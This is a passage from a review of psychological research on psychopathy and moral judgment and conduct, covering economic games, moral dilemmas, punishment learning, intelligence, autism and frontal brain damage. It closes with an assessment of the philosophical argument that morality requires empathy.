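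Results from other studies fit poorly with Mealey's view that people with primary psychopathy always cheat. People with primary traits change their offers depending on whether the recipient is a friend or a stranger and whether they are under threat, whereas someone who always cheats would offer equally little each time. This is unsurprising, since many psychopathic people are charming and manipulative.

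### Returning trust and staying cooperative

In the trust game, Ben decides how much to return of money that Anna did not have to give him, and she may be counting on getting some of it back. Gong and colleagues had 63 participants play Ben's role in many rounds. Participants guessed how much each partner expected them to return, decided how much to return, and said how guilty they would have felt if they had returned less. On average, they believed the partner expected 44% of the quadrupled sum, and they returned 36%.

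People with higher psychopathy scores expected to feel less guilt (*r* = −0.33). People with more fearless dominance returned less money (*r* = −0.26). Psychopathy scores were unrelated to how much money people thought their partners expected. Gong and colleagues conclude that people with psychopathic traits understand what others expect but give it less weight.

That conclusion fits earlier evidence that psychopathic people are roughly normal at working out what others think. But Gong and colleagues report correlations with how much people thought their partners expected, not with how accurate those guesses were. Someone who guesses too high in one round and too low in the next can have the same average as someone who is always right. The result also depended on the questionnaire, since scores on the Self-Report Psychopathy Scale were not significantly related to either guilt or the money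 returned. The link with guilt is partly circular, because psychopathy questionnaires include questions about guilt.

Gong and colleagues also fitted a model of guilt, in which people dislike returning less than their partner expects. This differs from disliking inequality, because a guilt-averse Ben would return very little if Anna expected very little. People with higher psychopathy scores were slightly less sensitive to guilt in this model (*r* = −0.28). Sensitivity to guilt was strongly correlated with how much people returned (*r* = 0.72), but this is weak evidence about causes, because the model estimates guilt sensitivity partly from the amounts people returned.

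The prisoner's dilemma can show whether someone is good at pursuing his own interests over time. In a study by Berg and colleagues, students played ten rounds against a computer playing tit-for-tat, a strategy that begins by cooperating and then copies the other player's previous move. With the payoffs described above, a player who always cooperates against tit-for-tat earns 30 euros. One who always defects earns 14, made up of 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the others. The best plan, which earns 32, is to cooperate nine times and defect in the last round, when the computer has no later round in which to copy the defection.

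Extra defections were therefore a poor way to make a profit, and a clever egoist who had worked out the computer's strategy would defect only once. The students defected 3.3 times on average, and those with more primary psychopathy defected more often (*r* = 0.31). They may not have noticed what the computer was doing, or may not have cared about imaginary money.

Rilling and colleagues found similar results against human partners in a brain-scanning experiment with 30 participants. High scorers, particularly men, defected more often and were less likely to keep cooperating after both players had cooperated. Their partners were also less likely to return their cooperation. Berg and colleagues report that high scorers had less amygdala activity when a partner defected on them, which might mean they found it less unpleasant and so learned less from it.

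Gillespie and colleagues cite an experiment with this game in which psychopaths competed more than non-offenders and earned more as a result. How much a defector earns depends on how readily the other player retaliates. Berg and colleagues describe a 1976 study in which people with high and low psychopathy did not differ in how often they defected. Primary psychopaths predicted their partner's next move as well as the comparison group did, but secondary psychopaths predicted it less well. An inability to predict others therefore cannot be the general reason why people with primary traits defect.

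### Machiavellian players

Machiavellian people should be better at this kind of strategy, if the theory is right that they are patient and calculating. Osumi and Ohira expect them to accept low offers in the ultimatum game, as earlier work by Meyer suggests. Osumi and Ohira also cite research by Spitzer and colleagues as evidence that some Machiavellian people, unlike psychopaths, respond emotionally and care about other people's payoffs.

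Berg and colleagues gave their students the Mach-IV as well as the psychopathy questionnaires. Students with higher Machiavellianism scores kept more money in the dictator game, and this correlation (0.35) was the strongest for any trait in that game. A student two standard deviations above average would keep about $7.30 of $10. Machiavellianism had almost no relation to rejecting low offers, with correlations of at most 0.08. In the inequity model, a highly Machiavellian person has an ordinary α and a low β, which means he resents unfair treatment about as much as anyone else but is more comfortable treating others unfairly.

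Students with higher Mach-IV scores also defected more often against tit-for-tat (*r* = 0.28). This does not look like patient scheming, because a schemer would have had good reason to keep the computer cooperative until the end. High scorers on the Mach-IV are known to be impulsive, which may explain the defections. Someone who agrees that most people are selfish may also expect a partner to defect and decide to defect first.

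### Principle or calculation

A person who was fair on principle would offer Ben the same amount whether or not he could reject it. Few people meet this standard. In Osumi's experiment, the threat of rejection made people less willing to choose very unfair splits, whatever their level of psychopathy, and the average Japanese student imagined giving a stranger over 100 yen more in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game. People with and without psychopathic traits differ mainly in how fairly they divide the money when the other person can't reject the split.

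People with strong psychopathic traits tend to give less when the other player cannot reject the offer, so a larger part of their fair behavior probably comes from calculation. The six low-anxiety psychopathic prisoners halved their offers in that situation, while most of the non-psychopathic men in the same prison still gave half the money. The student studies mostly found smaller differences in the same direction. An observer who saw only the prisoners' ultimatum offers would have had no reason to suspect that the psychopathic men cared less about fairness.

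The psychopathic men's reasons for giving anything in the dictator game are less clear. They may have cared somewhat about the other person, shared out of habit, or wanted to avoid looking greedy. Koenigs and colleagues had the men fold their answers so that the experimenter would not see them on the spot, but someone had to read the answers later to pay the men. If the psychopathic men gave nothing in a fully anonymous version while others kept giving, that would be strong evidence that they had been protecting their reputation. If they still gave a quarter of the money, they would seem to have some sense of fairness that does not depend on consequences, though a weaker one than most people have.

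## From knowing what is wrong to not doing it

Psychopathic people can usually tell which acts are wrong, and they answer moral dilemmas only slightly differently from others. Yet they break the law and hurt people more often than others do. Perhaps they don't care that an act is wrong, or what they choose to do differs from what they judge to be right. Perhaps being moral matters little to how they see themselves, or they fail to learn from punishment.

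### How large the gap is

*Psychopathy and dangerousness*, a review of earlier meta-analyses, found that psychopathy correlated 0.28 with outcomes such as aggression and reoffending. Marshall and colleagues found weaker correlations with answers to dilemmas (0.16) and with moral reasoning (0.10). *Intelligence (IQ) and Crime* (Fegadel and Jennings, 2016) describes a study of 231 prisoners in which the third with the highest psychopathy scores were four times as likely as the lowest third to commit a violent crime after release.

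The average hides a difference between the two halves of the PCL-R. These correlations come from one of the meta-analyses in the review.

| Outcome | Factor 1 (callous, manipulative) | Factor 2 (impulsive, antisocial) |
|---|---|---|
| Any reoffending | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| Violent reoffending | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| Sexual reoffending | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Violent rule-breaking in institutions | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Non-violent rule-breaking in institutions | 0.14 | 0.21 |

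Factor 2 predicts every outcome better than Factor 1, partly because its score counts past offending, which predicts future offending in anyone. Factor 1, which covers the traits that interest philosophers most, correlates only weakly with violent reoffending, hardly more than psychopathy correlates with unusual answers to moral dilemmas.

But correlations are a poor measure of the gap between knowing what is wrong and not doing it. Nearly everyone knows that robbing a stranger is wrong, so this knowledge can't correlate strongly with anything. We still need to explain why some people who know it rob strangers anyway.

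It is also uncertain whether the traits come before the conduct. *Psychopathy and dangerousness* cites research in which children with psychopathic tendencies went on to more severe and lasting antisocial behavior, even after adjustment for the severity of their early problems. But it also cites a long-term study in which changes in antisocial behavior were more likely to lead to psychopathic tendencies than the reverse. One possible explanation is that people who often hurt others get used to it.

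### Knowing and not caring

Cima and colleagues concluded that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care, as the title of their paper states. They reached this explanation largely by elimination. The psychopathic offenders' answers to moral dilemmas looked normal but their conduct did not, so the researchers reasoned that something other than knowledge had to be missing.

The explanation is plausible, but "not caring" is vague. A robber may not care about his victim, or he may feel sorry for her but want the money more. He may also not care whether robbery is wrong, which is different from not caring about her, since people can be kind without thinking about morality. And if the only evidence that he doesn't care is that he robbed her, the explanation is circular.

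The claim that psychopathic people know what is wrong but don't care therefore needs evidence that doesn't come from criminal records. In the study of 804 men, highly psychopathic prisoners reported less concern for others. A few low-anxiety psychopathic prisoners also gave away less money when the recipient couldn't refuse the split, but they still gave a quarter of it. This evidence suggests that psychopathic prisoners care less about others, rather than not at all.

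People who care less about their victims should be more willing to plan harm when they benefit from it. *Psychopathy and dangerousness* reports that scores on callousness questionnaires correlate more strongly with planned aggression (0.41) than with aggressive reactions to provocation (0.30). However, another meta-analysis in the same review found that psychopathy as a whole correlated equally, at 0.33, with violence used as a means to an end and violence in reaction to something. Indifference to the victim is a less obvious explanation for angry attacks, especially when the attacker gains nothing.

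### Judging one way and choosing another

People often do things they consider wrong, and this gap between judgment and choice could be wider in psychopathy. To test this, Tassy and colleagues gave 102 French students ten dilemmas and asked whether the action in each was acceptable and whether they would do it. Half the students answered the acceptability question first. In one dilemma, deadly fumes threaten 53 hospital patients, and the ventilation system could divert the fumes to a room with a single patient.

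Students who scored higher on the Levenson scale for primary psychopathy were more likely to choose the sacrifice but not significantly more likely to call it acceptable. If one student has a 50% chance of choosing the sacrifice and a 50% chance of calling it acceptable, the results imply that a student who scores ten points higher (nearly two standard deviations) has a 60% chance of choosing it and a 52% chance of calling it acceptable.

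This is weak evidence for a split, because one result can be significant and another not even if the difference between them is due to chance. Tassy and colleagues report no test of that difference. If the two estimates were independent, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in five. The same students answered both questions, so a proper test would probably be more sensitive.

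A larger study also linked psychopathic traits to moral judgment itself. In *Moral identity in psychopathy*, Glenn, Koleva and colleagues (2010) asked 214 online volunteers whether similar sacrifices were "morally appropriate". People who scored higher on the same psychopathy scale said yes more often (coefficient 0.27).

Koenigs and colleagues found an effect of psychopathy in offenders, but Cima and colleagues did not. The wording of the question can't explain the disagreement, because both studies asked "Would you ...?" Tassy and colleagues suggest that it does, but they incorrectly write that Cima and colleagues had asked what was moral.

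The split between judgment and choice seems to be ordinary. In half of Tassy and colleagues' dilemmas, the person to be sacrificed was a relative, such as a cousin. This lowered students' odds of choosing the sacrifice by about two thirds but barely changed whether they called it acceptable. *Discrepancies between judgment and choice of action in moral dilemmas* (Tassy, Oullier and colleagues, 2013) likewise found in 240 people that closeness to the victim influenced choices more than judgments.

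Imagined choices also have no real consequences. A student who says he would divert the fumes doesn't have to kill anyone, and he would be saving 53 people, which is very different from committing a robbery. A better test would tempt people to act selfishly. Researchers could "accidentally" overpay participants, see who keeps the money, and ask them on another occasion whether keeping it would be wrong.

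### Being moral as part of who one is

If Anna thinks of herself as honest, letting Ben take the blame for her mistake will bother her even if nobody finds out, but it may not if she mainly thinks of herself as clever. Psychologists use the term *moral identity* for how important moral traits are to a person's self-image. Glenn and colleagues cite research in which people whom others considered exceptionally moral had a strong moral identity but did not necessarily reason better about morality. A weak moral identity might explain why some people with sound moral judgment behave badly.

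Part of this idea was tested on visitors to a research website, who completed the Levenson psychopathy scale and read a list of traits such as caring, fair and hard-working. They then rated statements about their moral identity, such as "Being someone who has these characteristics is an important part of who I am." In a sample of 204 people, those with stronger psychopathic traits had a much weaker moral identity (a coefficient of −0.55). The result was almost the same in a second sample of 214 (−0.57).

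Moral judgment did not explain the link. In the second sample, the coefficient changed only from −0.57 to −0.54 when Glenn and colleagues accounted for people's answers to dilemmas.

These are some of the largest effects in research on psychopathy and morality, but they arise partly because the study asked similar questions twice. Someone who admits to selfish attitudes on the Levenson scale is unlikely to say that being caring is central to who he is. The study also didn't measure conduct, as Glenn and colleagues acknowledge, so it can't show that a weak moral identity leads to bad behavior. The reverse is also possible, because people who often lie may stop thinking of themselves as honest.

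Even people who scored high on psychopathy did not reject morality. On the questions about private self-image, participants averaged 5.9 on a seven-point scale. The predicted score for someone two standard deviations above average on psychopathy was about 4.6, still above the midpoint.

Glenn and colleagues also asked 221 people how important moral and non-moral traits, such as being logical or funny, were to them. People higher in psychopathy rated moral traits as less important (a correlation of −0.43), but psychopathy was unrelated to the importance of non-moral traits. This looks like indifference specifically to morality, but the scale for non-moral traits was unreliable (0.42, where 1 is perfect), and opposite links cancelled out in the overall result. Callous and manipulative people valued non-moral traits slightly more than others did, and impulsive people slightly less.

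### Failing to learn from punishment

Someone might care about morality and still behave badly because he keeps repeating acts that have gone wrong. Psychologists study this with tests of *passive avoidance*, which means learning not to do things that have led to punishment.

In the 1950s, David Lykken had people learn a sequence of lever presses in which some of the wrong levers gave an electric shock. Psychopathic participants learned the sequence about as well as others but were worse at avoiding the shocks, which fits his theory that they feel too little fear.

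Joseph Newman and his colleagues later proposed that the problem is attention. In a 1986 experiment by Newman and David Kosson, prisoners saw numbers on a screen and had to learn by trial and error which ones to respond to. When right responses earned money and wrong ones lost it, psychopathic men responded to more of the wrong numbers than other prisoners did. When the task involved only punishment, they did as well as the others. If the problem were a lack of fear of punishment, as Lykken proposed, they should have done badly in both versions.

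Newman calls the missing ability *response modulation*, which means pausing while pursuing a goal to take in information that doesn't serve it. He and his colleagues also used a card game in which players won most of the early rounds, but the chance of winning fell steadily to zero. Psychopathic prisoners kept playing too long and lost more money than the others. When everyone had to wait five seconds after each card, the psychopathic prisoners stopped about as early as the others. This suggests that they could understand the losses but hadn't stopped to think.

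This theory covers conduct that indifference to others doesn't explain, such as the way Cleckley's patients wrecked their own lives. It may also explain some violence, if a man in a fight doesn't notice that his opponent has given up. It fits planned crimes less well, because a man who spends a week preparing a fraud has had much longer to reflect than a five-second pause allows. Losing a few cents in a card game is also very different from going to prison, so performance in the game may be a poor guide to a criminal career.

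The theories also don't divide neatly into ones that explain impulsive people and ones that explain callous people. *Psychopathy and dangerousness* reports that disinhibition, the impulsive part of psychopathy, correlates at 0.47 with planned aggression and 0.43 with reactive aggression. If impulsive people's only problem were failing to stop and think, the correlation with planned aggression should be clearly weaker than the one with reactive aggression.

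### Whether intelligence holds people back

An intelligent person with psychopathic traits might see more clearly what he could lose by committing a crime. The psychologist Alfred Heilbrun proposed that intelligence protects such people from becoming violent. In *Cognitive Models of Criminal Violence Based Upon Intelligence and Psychopathy Levels* (1982), he studied 168 male prisoners and considered psychopathic men with low IQs the most at risk of becoming violent, because they combined poor impulse control with low empathy.

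He had a different explanation for violence by the more intelligent psychopathic men. They had more empathy and better impulse control, and he suggested that empathy could make them crueler by making them more aware of their victims' pain. This is speculative, but someone can understand suffering without wanting to prevent it.

Psychopathic men with low IQs can be the most violent group even if intelligence does not weaken the effect of psychopathy. Suppose intelligent prisoners without psychopathy have committed two violent offenses on average, psychopathy adds two, and low intelligence adds one. Psychopathic men with low intelligence would average five, the most of any group, but psychopathy would add two offenses whether a man was intelligent or not. Intelligence weakens the effect of psychopathy only if psychopathy adds fewer offenses among intelligent men.

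Walsh, Swogger and Kosson looked for such an effect in 674 prisoners and didn't find one, according to Fegadel and Jennings. Psychopathic men with low IQs were the most violent, but only because the two risks were additive.

Other studies have linked higher intelligence to more offending among people with psychopathic traits. Palo Alto University's *IQ Moderates the Relation between Psychopathy and Juvenile Offending* summarizes research by Hampton, Drabick and Steinberg in which young people with relatively high psychopathy and relatively high IQs offended the most. In *Verbal Ability and Delinquency*, callous participants with better verbal ability reported the most violent delinquency.

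Both results rely on young people's self-reports. If intelligent offenders are better at avoiding arrest, criminal records will make intelligence look more protective than it is. Self-reports avoid this problem, but people with better verbal ability may remember or describe more of what they did.

Fegadel and Jennings also analyzed data on federal prisoners and concluded that intelligent psychopathic men were more likely to use violence as a means to an end, as in a robbery. But their conclusion can't be relied on, because the coefficient in their table is negative (−0.519), which would normally mean that these men were less likely to use violence this way.

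*Psychopathy: Relations With Three Conceptions of Intelligence* (Watts, Salekin and colleagues, 2016) tested the idea on 1,257 American students with several measures of psychopathy, intelligence and misconduct. In most of the tests, intelligence made no detectable difference to the link between psychopathic traits and misconduct. In some it weakened the link, and in others it strengthened it. The models typically explained less than 1% of the differences in misconduct. With so many tests, some of the significant results are probably due to chance. The students had also been arrested only 0.12 times on average, which left little serious offending for intelligence to prevent.

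Before comparing people of different intelligence, researchers also need to know whether psychopathy ratings mean the same thing at different IQs, as Kim, Xu and Neumann (2024) point out in *Assessment of Psychopathy Among Justice-Involved Adult Males With Low Versus Average Intelligence*. A rater might, for instance, mistake a man's difficulty with planning for irresponsibility. Overall, there is no good evidence that intelligence reliably changes how people with psychopathic traits behave, in either direction.

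### High scorers without convictions

Many people with psychopathic traits have never been convicted of a crime. Their clean records don't show that these traits are compatible with decent conduct, because people can behave badly without being convicted. Glenn and colleagues cite two studies, from 1994 and 2001, in which people in the community with stronger psychopathic traits behaved worse, even if they had never been convicted.

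In the 2001 study, Ishikawa and colleagues compared psychopathic men with and without convictions. The unconvicted men's hearts responded more strongly to stress, and they did better on a test of flexible thinking. Nervousness and good planning might help people avoid committing crimes, or might only help them avoid getting caught. The groups were small, so neither explanation is secure.

*Psychopathy, intelligence and conviction history*, a German study, found that people who scored high on interpersonal traits, such as charm and deceit, were more intelligent than those who scored high on antisocial traits, but less intelligent than those who scored low on both. These results give little support to the popular image of the brilliant charmer whom nobody suspects.

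The PCL-R makes unconvicted people with high scores hard to find. Someone with no criminal history gets no points for juvenile delinquency or for committing many kinds of crime, so he needs 30 of the remaining 36 points to reach the usual cut-off. Questionnaires that leave out crime avoid this problem, but they agree poorly with the PCL-R on the callous traits. To learn whether some people with these traits treat others decently, researchers would have to ask those people's partners, friends and colleagues, because courts have no record of most lies and broken promises.

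## Autism and brain injury as comparison cases

Psychopathy combines several traits, so when a psychopathic person gives an odd answer to a dilemma or hurts someone, it is hard to know which trait is responsible. Two other groups help separate these traits. Many autistic people have trouble working out what other people think but still care about them. Some people with damage to the front of the brain lose much of their guilt and compassion after decades of ordinary moral life.

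### Autistic children and an unreasonable complaint

In 1996 Blair gave the moral/conventional task to two groups of autistic children. Leslie, Mallon and DiCorcia (2006), in *Transgressors, victims, and cry babies*, explain that one group could pass false-belief tests, such as understanding that Tom can be mistaken about where his sandwich is, and the other could not. Both groups distinguished moral wrongs, such as hitting, from broken conventions, such as wearing pajamas to school. Children can apparently make this distinction without understanding that other people can have false beliefs.

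This fits the theory behind Blair's 1995 study of psychopathic men, which requires only that a child finds another child's crying unpleasant, not that they can work out what the other child is thinking. Blair later reported that autistic children have the bodily responses that accompany empathy.

Leslie and colleagues noticed that children who simply dislike anything that makes someone cry would pass the task without making a moral judgment. They therefore wrote a story in which James and Tammy each have a cookie, and James wants both. Tammy eats her own, and James bursts into tears. They told it to 15 preschoolers and to 17 autistic children, who were about twelve on average but had the vocabulary of a typical five-year-old. Both groups generally thought Tammy had done nothing wrong, although they condemned a girl who pulled another girl's hair and made her cry.

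Distress alone is therefore not enough to make children condemn an act. They also seem to consider whether the person crying has a fair complaint. Blair could still be right that children first learn from other people's crying that hurting people is bad.

The evidence about permission is weaker. When the teacher allowed hair-pulling or hitting, about 70% of answers in each group still rejected it, compared with half for breaches of convention. Turiel's account predicts that permission should matter mainly for conventions, but it softened both kinds of judgment, and the difference was not significant. The preschoolers showed the same pattern, so the likely reason is that two stories of each kind were too few to detect a difference.

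Margoni and Surian (2016), in *Mental State Understanding and Moral Judgment in Children with Autistic Spectrum Disorder*, read such results less generously. In most of these stories a bad intention leads to a bad outcome, so a child who looks only at the outcome will answer correctly. Intention and outcome differ if Mia knocks Tom over by accident, or throws a stone at him and misses. Margoni and Surian conclude that autistic children rely heavily on outcomes and other external factors. However, a child who judged by outcomes alone should have blamed Tammy for James's tears.

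*Moral Foundations Theory Among Autistic and Neurotypical Children* reports that autistic children judge much as other children do, but when asked why, they more often repeat the story or give a short, concrete reason. Blair's psychopathic men also gave unusual reasons, seldom mentioning the victim. A short answer from an autistic child may reflect difficulty with language, so it does not show a lack of concern for the victim.

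### What autistic people feel for others

In a well-known argument, the philosopher Jeanette Kennett claims that autism shows people can be moral without empathy. Her argument depends on autistic people lacking the relevant kind of empathy. Leslie and colleagues repeat an older view that autistic people do lack it, citing research in which autistic children showed little response even when their own mothers were in distress.

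But a child who seems unresponsive may still feel a great deal. Suppose an autistic colleague sees Ben crying at his desk. She may not realize that he feels humiliated, may not know what to say, or may be so upset that she leaves the room. She looks cold to the rest of the office, although she is having trouble understanding the situation or is overwhelmed by distress.

The general claim that autistic people lack empathy is wrong because trouble with cognitive empathy, which is common in autism, is not the same as a lack of concern. Some autistic adults say they feel more empathy for other autistic people and for animals than for their non-autistic peers.

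Some autistic people report less concern for others, but this may be due to alexithymia, which is difficulty identifying one's own feelings. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* cites research in which as many as half of autistic people had clinical levels of alexithymia. Researchers who don't account for it can easily attribute its effects to autism. For this reason, Brewer, Marsh and colleagues (2015) matched autistic and non-autistic people for alexithymia before comparing their moral judgments in *The Impact of Autism Spectrum Disorder and Alexithymia on Judgments*.

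Patil, Melsbach and colleagues (2016), in *Divergent roles of autistic and alexithymic traits in utilitarian moral judgments*, gave sacrificial dilemmas to autistic adults. Their answers were normal on average, but this average seemed to combine two opposite tendencies. People with stronger autistic traits were less willing to harm one person to save several, apparently because demanding social situations distressed them more. People with stronger alexithymia were more willing, apparently because they felt less concern for the victim.

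These tendencies appeared after Patil and colleagues adjusted for the overlap between the two traits, and such adjustments can be unstable. An earlier study had found that autistic people accepted more sacrifices than others. If Patil and colleagues are right, the autistic participants in that study may have done so because more of them had alexithymia.

Autism is therefore poor evidence that people can be moral without affective empathy or concern, because most autistic people seem to have both. It is better evidence that basic moral judgment doesn't require much skill at inferring other people's mental states. Psychopathic people are roughly normal at this but feel less for others, so a difference in moral judgment between the two groups could indicate what feeling contributes, but few studies have given both groups the same task.

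### Losing guilt and compassion as an adult

The ventromedial prefrontal cortex lies in the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, above the eyes. According to *Behavioral effects of congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex malformation*, adults who suffer damage there typically keep normal language, memory and general intelligence, but become self-centered and emotionally flat, lose empathy and have outbursts when frustrated.

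In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (2007), Koenigs, Young and colleagues tested six such patients. Four had suffered a burst artery, and two had undergone tumor surgery. Their IQs ranged from 84 to 143. A neuropsychologist used interviews and relatives' reports to rate their capacity for empathy, embarrassment and guilt, and found a severe loss of all three in five patients and a milder loss in the sixth. The comparison groups were 12 people with damage elsewhere in the brain and 12 healthy people.

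The patients gave normal answers to impersonal dilemmas. They also rejected all eight personal acts that nearly everyone in the comparison groups rejected, such as abandoning a baby to avoid caring for it. But on 13 harder dilemmas, such as whether to smother a baby to save a group of people, their odds of saying yes were 4.7 times those of the healthy group. If a healthy person had a 20% chance of accepting such an act, a patient would have a 54% chance.

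Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients still knew two rules, to avoid harming people and to do what helps the most people. When only the first rule applied, they gave the usual answer. When the rules conflicted, healthy people recoiled from the harm, but the patients lacked that reaction and chose the option that saved more lives.

This is plausible, though the dilemmas can't show whether the patients gave less weight to the rule against harm or more weight to the lives saved. The question was "Would you ...?", so their answers may reflect what they would choose to do more than what they judged to be right. Six patients is also a very small sample. Even if a third of all people with this damage would accept at least one of the eight acts that others reject, a group of six would include none of them about 9% of the time.

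The same kind of damage makes people less calculating when someone treats them unfairly. Koenigs and Tranel (2007), in *Irrational economic decision-making after ventromedial prefrontal damage*, gave patients 22 offers to split $10. The patients rejected offers of $3, $2 and $1 more often than the comparison groups did, as the low-anxiety psychopathic prisoners had.

The two results seem to conflict, because the patients appear too unemotional in one task and too emotional in the other. Koenigs and colleagues explain that the damage weakens feelings for others but also makes it harder to control anger at an insult. *The role of social cognition in decision making*, a review, points to a difference between the tasks: players in the ultimatum game could gain or lose real money, while the dilemma about smothering a baby was hypothetical. In either case, these patients have lost some emotions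 and control over other emotions, which makes them a less clean test of what empathy contributes.

Economic games also support the idea that the patients feel less guilt. Under the inequity model, the six patients in *Economic Games Quantify Diminished Sense of Guilt* were less bothered by having more than the other player.

Patients with prefrontal damage also have somewhat impaired moral judgment outside extreme dilemmas. *Prefrontal Damage Impairs Judgment of Intent* (2010) tested nine of these patients on cases such as attempted murder. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, a review, summarizes this line of research as showing that such patients judge mainly by the outcome and neglect the intention. Someone who judges this way would think a poisoner had not done much wrong if the victim survived. Margoni and Surian describe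 a similar reliance on outcomes in autistic children, who have difficulty understanding intentions. The patients with prefrontal damage may instead understand that the poisoner meant to kill but not react to it.

### Injuries in early childhood

Adults with this damage had decades to learn moral rules before they lost the feelings that usually go with them, but people who suffered it early in childhood did not. *The Psychosocial Impact of Neurobehavioral Disability* describes two such early cases, which Anderson and colleagues reported in 1999.

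A vehicle had run over the first patient when she was 15 months old. She seemed to recover within days, but from the age of three she hardly responded to punishment. As a teenager she stole, lied constantly and attacked people, and she never expressed remorse. When she had a baby, she was dangerously insensitive to its needs. The second patient had lost part of his right frontal lobe to tumor surgery at three months. He became a petty thief who threatened people, lied for no apparent reason and neglected his own child. Both had normal intelligence, devoted middle-class parents and well-adjusted siblings.

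At ages 20 and 23, two people who had been injured early in life thought about moral dilemmas mainly in terms of avoiding punishment, which is typical of ten-year-olds. People injured as adults can usually still state moral rules and solve hypothetical social problems. Anderson and colleagues had studied more than 25 of them, who generally did not steal or attack people.

The two patients resembled psychopathic people, but not completely. Their aggression was impulsive rather than planned, and neither was a clever manipulator. Their attempts to hide what they had done were childishly transparent.

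Taber-Thomas, Asp and colleagues later compared early and late injuries more systematically in *Arrested development* (2014). They gave 50 scenarios of the kind used with the six adult patients to people who had suffered ventromedial damage at 16 or younger. Such injuries are so rare that any group of these patients will be small. A University of Iowa news release, *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical* (2014), gives the main results, which the table compares with those for people injured as adults.

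| Proposed act | Injured as adults | Injured as children or teenagers |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish, such as harming an annoying boss | Normally rejected it | Accepted it more often |
| Helpful but against a rule, such as lying to protect others from injury | Normal | Normal |
| Sacrificing one person to save several | Accepted it more often | Accepted it more often |

People injured before age five accepted the most selfish acts, followed by those injured during their school years. People injured between 30 and 60, like healthy people, accepted hardly any. This is surprising because young brains often recover better from injury. Taber-Thomas and colleagues also found this acceptance of selfish acts in people with psychopathy.

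The patients injured early still showed some concern for others, since they accepted breaking rules in most cases where it would protect other people. Taber-Thomas thinks they had trouble weighing others' welfare against their own interests, which fits the results better than a complete lack of moral understanding.

### Learning what is wrong and using that knowledge

The comparison suggests that people may need emotion to acquire moral understanding but not each time they use it. Hearing plays a similar role in speech. A person who goes deaf at forty can still talk, but a child born deaf has far more trouble learning to. Similarly, an adult who loses the capacity for guilt may remember that it is wrong to harm an annoying boss, while a child who never had that capacity may not properly learn this.

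If this is right, feeling may have shaped the good judgments of adult patients years earlier, so those judgments don't show that morality is independent of feeling. The poor judgments of people injured in infancy also don't show that a feeling must accompany every moral judgment.

Recent research on learning supports part of this account. *Ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions disrupt learning to reward others* reports that damage to two neighboring areas in this part of the brain specifically impaired people's ability to learn which choices earned rewards for someone else. Such damage may therefore disrupt moral learning at any age but do less harm to adults because they have already learned the basic rules. However, learning which choices reward another person is much simpler than learning why cruelty is wrong.

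The data support the distinction only modestly. The most detailed evidence of arrested moral reasoning comes from the two patients reported in 1999. Two other adults with early damage to both frontal lobes also reasoned immaturely, but they had come to doctors' attention because of their behavior. Children who had similar injuries but turned out well would be less likely to appear in such reports.

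A more basic problem is that early damage affects much more than empathy. Both of the 1999 patients failed a planning puzzle, and both kept choosing cards that paid well at first but lost money in the long run. At three, the girl did not respond to punishment. These children may have failed to learn from other people's tears, as Blair's theory would suggest, or from bad consequences of any kind, and we cannot tell which from their injuries. The injuries are good evidence that a particular part of the brain matters for moral development, but weaker evidence that empathy does.

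Adults with this brain damage can judge simple cases adequately without much guilt or compassion, but they make unusual judgments about sacrifices and failed attempts to harm someone. Feeling may therefore still contribute to harder judgments long after a person has learned the rules.

### Children with callous-unemotional traits

Some children with no brain injury show little guilt or concern for others. Psychologists call these traits *callous-unemotional* and regard them as a possible precursor of adult psychopathy. If moral learning depends on feeling, these children should both care less about doing wrong and have trouble learning which acts are wrong.

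*The Association Between Callous–Unemotional Traits, Externalizing Problems, and Gender* found that callous-unemotional traits in adolescents were associated with unusual moral feelings but not with poor moral knowledge. Adolescents with strong traits could identify the emotions other people would have after doing something wrong, but when they imagined doing it themselves, they expected to feel more happiness and excitement and less guilt and fear. Adolescents with behavior problems such as aggression, by contrast, also misjudged how others would feel.

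This is evidence against the strongest version of the acquisition view, on which a child who feels little guilt could not learn what morality requires. However, part of the result is circular, because lack of guilt is one of the traits that define the group. Guilt and moral judgment may also be less separate than the result suggests, since Vasconcelos, Viding and colleagues (2021), in *Callous-Unemotional Traits Moderate Anticipated Guilt and Wrongness Judgments to Everyday Moral Transgressions*, link the traits to both guilt and judgments of how wrong an act is.

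These adolescents may also have felt more for others when they were younger. *Morality in middle childhood* distinguishes children who may have a biological deficit in processing emotion from those who may have become detached to cope with a harsh environment. A boy who stopped feeling for others at eight could have learned from their distress before then, much like an adult who learned the rules before a brain injury. To find out whether a child can learn right from wrong without feeling for others, researchers would have to measure very young children's responses to distress and test their moral judgment years later.

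## What follows for the claim that morality needs empathy

Moral sentimentalists, who follow David Hume, hold that moral judgment depends on feeling. Moral rationalists, many of whom follow Immanuel Kant, hold that it depends on reason. The sentimentalist argument from psychopathy has three premises:

1. Psychopathic people lack affective empathy.
2. Their reason is intact.
3. They lack moral competence.

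If the second and third premises are true, reason is not enough for moral competence. Sentimentalists then conclude that empathy is needed. This step is the weakest, because psychopathic people may also lack something else that matters, such as fear or guilt.

The mirror image of this argument has two premises:

1. Psychopathic people lack affective empathy.
2. They make normal moral judgments.

If both are true, moral judgment does not need empathy.

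The first argument works only if psychopathic people fail at morality, and the second only if they succeed. But people can succeed at one part of morality and fail at another, for example by judging correctly that an act is wrong and doing it anyway. Finlay (2011), in *The Selves and the Shoemaker*, finds a similar ambiguity in the philosopher David Shoemaker's argument that psychopaths are not criminally responsible. Finlay points out that "emotional deficit", "insensitivity to moral reasons" and "moral judgment" can each mean several things, and he thinks Shoemaker's argument either changes their meaning partway through or conflicts with the evidence.

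### How the premises hold up

| Premise | Findings in favor | Findings against |
|---|---|---|
| They lack affective empathy | They report less concern for others, and some studies find weaker responses to other people's pain | The reduction is moderate at most, and they seem able to respond more when they try |
| Their reason is intact | Their average intelligence is almost normal | They often overlook information that doesn't serve their current goal |
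| They lack moral competence | They give less weight to rules against harm, and they behave worse | Most can recognize obvious wrongs, and their moral reasoning is at most slightly less developed |

The findings against the third premise support the mirror argument but don't establish it, because psychopathic people's judgments are not entirely normal. Both arguments also depend on evidence from people who lack empathy, so evidence from people who have somewhat less of it and judge almost normally proves very little.

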